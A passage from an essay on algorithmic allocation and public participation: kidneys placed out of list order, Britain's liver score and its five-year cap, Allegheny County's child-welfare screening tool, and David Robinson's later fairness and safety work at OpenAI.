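But a surgeon cannot take back a kidney from the person who received it, so a successful challenge after the system takes effect mostly helps future patients. If LYFT had gone into force, some older people would have died before anyone could collect evidence against it. Forecasting and early participation are more useful when mistakes are irreversible, as they are in kidney allocation. Later challenges are more useful when designers cannot predict how people will use a system, which also turned out to be true of the kidney system.

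### Kidneys that skip the list

The ranking formula matters only if kidneys follow the ranking, and by 2024 more than a fifth of transplanted kidneys did not. Organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that recover organs from donors, are supposed to offer each kidney in the order of the software's list. An organisation that fears a kidney will spoil before anybody accepts it may instead offer it directly to a hospital that seems likely to accept. That hospital can give the kidney to any of its patients. The hospitals that the organisation skipped may never know that the kidney was available, so their patients do not even have the minimum that Raji asks for.

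Transplanting organs out of waiting-list order used to be rare. About one transplanted organ in 45 went out of order in 2018, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 328 such kidneys in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 per cent of that year's transplants from deceased donors. Organ procurement organisations also left the list much sooner, first departing from it at a median of position 466 in 2020 and position 29 in 2024. In one case from a New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), a kidney went to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

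The usual defence is that these are poor kidneys that would otherwise go to waste. Yu and colleagues tested it cleverly, using 4,313 donors who had one kidney transplanted in order and the other out of order. The first kidney typically went to the ninth person on the list, so the donor's kidneys were hardly impossible to place. The second typically went to somebody around position 462. The recipients differed too:

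| Recipients | In order | Out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Privately insured | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |

The last row is a particular problem for the 2014 reform. The reform's fairest change was to count waiting time from the start of dialysis, but kidneys allocated out of order went to people who had spent two fewer years on dialysis.

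The pairs were not perfectly matched, however. More of the out-of-order kidneys were right kidneys, which surgeons tend to find harder to transplant. The study also covers only donors whose kidneys were transplanted, so it cannot show how many would have gone unused if everyone had kept to the list. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted.

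Pollack and colleagues propose a rule for the exceptions. Their software estimates p, the probability that somebody will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They give a cost of 1 to keeping a kidney on the list when nobody takes it early, and a cost of β to skipping the list unnecessarily. The expected costs are then 1 − p and βp, so it is better to stay on the list when:

p ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

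The researchers mainly use a β of 0.5, which treats risking a wasted kidney as twice as bad as needlessly skipping people. A kidney then stays on the list only if its chance of early acceptance is at least two in three. With a β of 2, one in three would be enough. They tested several models on past kidneys with a KDPI below 85 per cent. At a β of 0.5, the most accurate model would have diverted two-thirds of the hard-to-place kidneys and 13.7 per cent of those accepted early. A written rule would be easier to audit than a phone call to a favoured hospital. But choosing β is a moral decision, much like choosing the weight on longevity in 2014, and by Robinson's reasoning patients should have a say in it.

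Auditing may have contributed to the problem. Yu and colleagues note that regulators had begun to hold procurement organisations accountable for how many of their kidneys were transplanted. The 2021 geographic rules had also made placing a kidney more complicated. An organisation under pressure to place kidneys has a good reason to call a hospital that will take one, and it is not assessed on how many people it skips.

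The government has since started measuring that as well. In February 2025 it ordered the network to produce a plan for bringing its members into compliance, and that August it launched a public dashboard. The dashboard showed that 15.2 per cent of all organs went out of order in June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. For kidneys, the rate fell from 20.2 per cent in the year to October 2024 to 16.8 per cent in the following year, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, one of whose authors sits on the network's board. Among the best fifth of kidneys, 5.6 per cent still went out of order. The study cannot separate the effect of federal pressure from that of a change in how the network scores kidneys. The board's April 2026 summary (OPTN, 2026) also reports a decline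 since 2025 and attributes it to the increased oversight.

The counts are less reliable than they look. Procurement organisations enter a code to explain why they bypassed a patient, and researchers have to decide which codes and typed comments mean that a kidney was allocated out of sequence. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* argues that irregular coding hides some of these allocations. According to the board's summary, the network had consistently tracked offers only for organs that were transplanted. A working group has now written a standard definition of an offer, which requires an electronic record.

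The government is also changing who does the checking. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, now writes a monthly report on each procurement organisation. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* explains that the real reports stay private because their small numbers could identify patients. HRSA's *A Year in Review* says the agency is also ending the separation between the network's data and SRTR's. Shared data could prevent some discrepancies and still allows for an independent analyst, but an auditor who uses the same records as the operator will have more trouble noticing errors in them.

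SRTR was in place throughout the years when skipping patients on the transplant waiting list went from rare to routine. Outside researchers could get the data and published on it, which supports Robinson's case for keeping it open. The practice still spread to all 56 procurement organisations by 2024, because SRTR and the researchers could reveal violations but could not enforce the rules.

The delay may have reduced public confidence in the system. Robinson considers that confidence essential because every organ is a gift. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donations from people who had recently died fell in 2025 for the first time in over a decade, and that there were 116 fewer kidney transplants than in 2024. The nonprofit that analysed the figures saw signs of public mistrust. A fall that small could have other causes, but people who doubt that the list is run honestly have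 less reason to sign up as donors.

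## How far the lessons carry to other algorithms

The transplant system needs public confidence because people can refuse to donate. Most of the other software that worries Robinson is used on people who have no similar way to withhold something the system needs. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he came to the kidney case after seeing things go wrong in courtrooms and welfare offices. In the talk that Hendrix transcribed, he suggested applying the lessons of the kidney case to criminal justice, welfare and perhaps hiring.

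### Courts, employers and shelter beds

Robinson has worked on pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates how dangerous an arrested person is before a judge decides whether to hold that person until trial. He told the Russell Sage Foundation that people in jail struggle to defend themselves because they can't go out and gather evidence, and that prosecutors often offer to release them if they plead guilty. The way the software displays its estimate also matters. In *Aux algorithmes, citoyens !*, a French review of Robinson's book, Le Clainche-Piel (2024) picks out his example of a tool that sorts defendants into green, yellow and red. A judge may read red as a stop sign, although it represents a probability that the designers chose to show as a colour.

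Defendants, victims and neighbours could usefully argue about where the red category should begin. But the comparison with kidneys is imperfect, because a shortage of organs means some patients must go without, while no shortage forces a court to jail anyone. Narayanan and colleagues think the deeper question is whether a prediction can justify taking away a person's freedom, especially one that is barely more accurate than a coin flip. A committee set up to adjust the score would probably never consider that question.

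Robinson thinks elections often fail to get shared values into public software. Voters do control this software indirectly, through the officials they elect, and Robinson calls that a fine starting intuition. But lawyers and court officials may not understand the ethical choices in a tool they use every day. New York City used algorithms to assign pupils to public high schools for years before Mayor Bill de Blasio directed that the algorithms be made public.

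He is less certain about private organisations, where his answer is "it depends". A public university spends taxpayers' money, so it has a strong reason to explain how it hands out places, but a seminary may not. Some legislatures do set rules for private companies, such as telling car insurers not to penalise customers who defaulted on a loan because a relative was dying. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have also proposed measures to promote community input into high-stakes algorithms, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of a radio interview with him.

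Le Clainche-Piel objects that Robinson avoids asking why powerful companies want to keep control of their algorithms. This is a serious gap because the kidney network had no shareholders, while a firm that profits from keeping its hiring formula secret is unlikely to invite rejected applicants to rewrite it unless required by law.

Robinson most readily accepts an objection from Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* examines the algorithm that ranks homeless people for shelter in Los Angeles. Eubanks argues that people got so excited about a fair ranking that they lost sight of the shortage of beds. If 1,000 people need shelter and a city has 100 beds, any ranking leaves 900 people without a bed. Robinson takes this as a warning about his own approach, because he saw people's attention narrow in the same way during the kidney debate.

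Eubanks's objection is stronger for shelter than for kidneys. A city can pay for more beds, much as Congress paid for more dialysis in 1972, so a long debate about who gets a bed first may let politicians avoid the expense. Nobody can simply order more kidneys. Robinson did tell Data & Society about research on artificial kidneys and animal transplants, and he doubts that never paying donors is the wisest policy. Even a city that is building shelters has to decide who gets a bed tonight, so the ranking still deserves some attention.

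### What was special about kidneys

Robinson admits that the kidney case had unusual advantages. Organs are not for sale, and the system depends on donations, so the people who run it regard public confidence as critical. He said this might make the procedure hard to "transplant" into other fields. He also thought it important that a fairly small group of patients and doctors dealt with one another for years. When asked about rationing COVID-19 vaccines, he said time mattered too, because officials could deliberate about vaccines in a way they could not about ventilators.

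Robinson describes the rule that gives patients and donor families a quarter of the board's seats, but he doesn't list it among the special circumstances. It probably belongs there, because it guaranteed them seats whether or not the experts wanted to listen.

Peixoto's review of the book, *Citizen Participation for Better Algorithms*, suggests that scale also matters. Peixoto thinks local bodies would probably have allocated organs less well than the single national system did, although supporters of participatory democracy usually favour local decisions. This is conjecture, because the United States never ran a local alternative alongside the national system, but it fits Robinson's point that a large system can spread the cost of good analysis over many decisions.

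Another advantage of the kidney debate was that everyone in it agreed that somebody had to choose who got each organ, though they disagreed about how.

Britain's formula for allocating livers and the software that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect both show how much these conditions matter.

| Condition in the kidney case | Does Robinson concede it? | British livers | Allegheny County |
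|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can buy the resource | Yes | Present | Does not apply |
| The system needs willing donors | Yes | Present | Absent |
| Affected people have guaranteed seats | Describes it, but not as special | Patient groups could comment | No sign of it |
| One national body decides | No, Peixoto adds it | Present since 2018 | A county agency decides |
| Affected people and experts meet for years | Yes | Unclear | Six project meetings |
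| Everyone agrees that somebody must choose | No | Present | Disputed |

### The British liver score

Britain replaced its regional liver schemes with a national algorithm in 2018. For each liver, the software uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to calculate a Transplant Benefit Score:

score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

The British formula looks like LYFT, which the American kidney committees abandoned, but it counts only the next five years. Its developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that.

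The limit removes most of the difference between patients who get a transplant. About 85 per cent of them survive five years. If the deaths among the other 15 per cent were spread evenly over the period, the average survival counted would be:

0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 2.5 ≈ 4.6 years

Narayanan and colleagues put the figure at about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The first part of the score therefore hardly varies, and a patient's place depends mainly on how soon that patient would die without a transplant. Younger patients tend to survive longer without one, so they score lower. An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

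| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years with a transplant | 35 | 15 |
| Expected years without one | 7 | 2 |
| Lifetime gain | 28 | 13 |
| Years counted with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years counted without one | 4 | 2 |
| Score | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years but gets a fifth of the score. LYFT would have favoured the 30-year-old, which is why older Americans fought it. With the five-year cap, much the same idea put younger patients at a disadvantage.

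A patient group spotted the problem in 2015 and objected through official channels that the cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain, and that these patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives. The cap was still in place at the launch in 2018 and after a revision in 2022.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned of the score by accident, according to a Financial Times investigation that Narayanan and colleagues describe. When she asked the National Health Service (NHS) to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She worked out how age affected the score by using a web calculator built by a surgeon and his team. Her doctors could not override the result, and she had no way to appeal. A Birmingham liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority,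 however ill they were. A 2024 study in The Lancet confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

Letting doctors make exceptions would not necessarily be fairer. In the Columbia discussion, J. Nathan Matias gave the example of medical crowdfunding, where donors help the people whose stories move them. He said that more than 40 per cent of American COVID campaigns raised nothing, while 1 per cent of campaigns received a quarter of the money. Deborah Raji agreed that people have biases, but worried that algorithms can't recognise the exceptions that people would. An appeals process with published grounds would at least have given Meredith a way to make her argument.

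Follow-up studies found that the liver score saved more lives than the system it replaced, although Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from judging need better or from sharing livers nationally.

It isn't clear why the NHS kept the cap. The developers may not have realised how badly it would affect the young. Clive Grawe had a chart in Dallas showing how each age group's share of kidneys would change, and a similar chart for livers would have been hard to ignore. Public descriptions of the British score instead emphasised the list of inputs, which gave readers little idea of the effect of predicting only five years ahead.

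The British case weakens any claim that a national system with willing donors and public consultation will get such choices right. It also complicates Peixoto's point, since a national formula spreads its mistakes across the country. Venkatachalapathy (2025), in *Participatory Engineering of Algorithmic Social Technologies*, a review in Harvard Data Science Review, concludes from Robinson's book that we need participatory organisations that can adapt and evolve. The NHS revised its formula once, but it fixed a different fault and left the one patients had reported.

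### Child welfare in Allegheny County

Child welfare offices receive more reports than they can investigate. Robinson worries that the data used to rank those reports comes from past investigations and contact with public services. Wealthier families use fewer public services, so an office is less likely to select them for investigation even when the same things happen in their homes.

Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to score families when somebody calls its hotline. The county describes its four years of work on the tool as a model of responsible governance. It held a competitive tender, commissioned an ethics review and published evaluations. In its FAQ, the county says community engagement was "a priority for the County throughout the project" and counts six meetings devoted to the tool, three of them held early to collect feedback.

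In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined what the official documents recorded about that engagement. The outside stakeholders named in the documents include service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but families whose data goes into the tool never appear as participants. At the community meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned.

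Some families had a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign that a parent is dangerous. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that addressed this as a design question. The ethics reviewers asked whether the tool was accurate and found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate one. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the county's categories excluded the objection before participation began. They call this a "legibility trap", in which an institution takes in only the comments that fit its forms.

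The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. All eight Allegheny documents in the study are official, so they don't rule out that someone raised poverty at a meeting. The objection comes from separate research with affected families, published in 2019. Vaithianathan co-wrote that research and was also first author of the report on the tool's development, so at least one of the people behind the tool heard the objection, though by then the county had been using the tool for about three years.

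Ordinary auditing would not have settled the dispute either. Pandey and Saxena cite an analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the cases chosen for investigation, and that the call screeners' judgement reduced it to 9 per cent. That is a good reason to keep the screeners, but a family that objects to the use of poverty as evidence would still object if the disparity were zero.

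The biggest difference from the kidney case is that some families in Allegheny questioned whether the county should score them in this way at all. Patients in Dallas wanted a better ranking, which a committee could give them, but a design meeting has little to offer someone who doesn't want to be scored this way.

Pandey and Saxena found more promise in Oakland, California, where people can reject new surveillance technology. The city council may approve it only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission is independent of the police, the city bears the burden of proof, and the police must report every year. Even so, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue those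 requests, the kind of gap Robinson's shared infrastructure is supposed to fill.

According to Pandey and Saxena, their theory would fail if good participatory design had ever produced real accountability for a public AI system without outside legal authority. The kidney case doesn't refute them, because federal law backed the process. But it should make them less pessimistic about persuasion, since the experts failed to get LYFT adopted even though patients held only a quarter of the votes and had no veto.

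### Finding the whiteboard in a learned system

At Data & Society, Robinson answered a question about AI by saying that "there's always a whiteboard somewhere." He gave the example of a self-driving car, whose software somebody at the company keeps adjusting and checking. He added that regulators who found the whiteboard would also need experts and shared analysis to understand it.

Even with rules that people write by hand, it can be hard to tell moral choices from technical ones. As Robinson was finishing his book, data scientists at UNOS called to ask how many decimal places an allocation score should have. If two patients' scores differ only in the fourteenth decimal place, the difference has no medical meaning, and giving the kidney to the higher scorer amounts to tossing a coin. The data scientists thought that if the system was going to toss a coin, it should do so openly.

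A learned system also behaves in ways that nobody chose. The British liver score is a simple example, because its developers estimated its weights from patient records. They chose the five-year cap, which patients found and objected to, but nobody decided that people with cancer should go to the back of the queue. The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different data sources. Together, the models predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. Reading the formula did not reveal the problem, which appeared only when researchers ran simulated patients through it.

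Robinson's reply is therefore only partly right. Somebody still decides whether to use a learned system, and the public can demand a say in that decision. But nobody can approve or reject behaviour that no one has looked for, so the choice of tests becomes one of the most important things to discuss.

### Robinson's work at OpenAI

Robinson later helped to design tests of this kind. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), on which he is the third author, examined whether OpenAI's chatbots treat users differently according to their gender or race. The paper contrasts possible unfairness to the person using the software with the older problem of institutions judging people, as when an employer screens CVs.

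The researchers compared responses across demographic groups and used a language model to look for harmful stereotypes in the differences. They tested six models on millions of interactions, covering 66 tasks, two genders and four races, and human raters' judgements supported the language model's. The study shows that a company can audit a learned system at very large scale. But OpenAI was testing its own products, without the separation between operator and auditor that Robinson admired in the transplant system. Someone also had to choose the tasks, the groups and the definition of a harmful stereotype, and users might want to discuss those choices.

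Robinson played a smaller part in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues about AI that pursues complex goals with little supervision. OpenAI's page for the paper lists him as a contributing author, behind three lead authors. The paper calls for the parties who build, deploy and use such systems to agree on baseline responsibilities.

Much of his other work was on system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. He led the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). System cards are a form of transparency, so Robinson's warning that knowledge doesn't always mean power applies to them too.

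In his resignation essay, which The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026, Robinson argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". OpenAI's approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system, look for problems and then improve its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

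Robinson does not appear to have publicly linked his work at OpenAI to the kidney case. His criticism does resemble the argument for forecasting, since trial and error is a poor method when a mistake can't be undone. But according to Constantin, Robinson proposed running AI laboratories with the rigour of nuclear plants, which rely on trained staff who follow strict procedures. That could make AI much safer without settling the question in his book of who besides the experts should decide what risks are acceptable.
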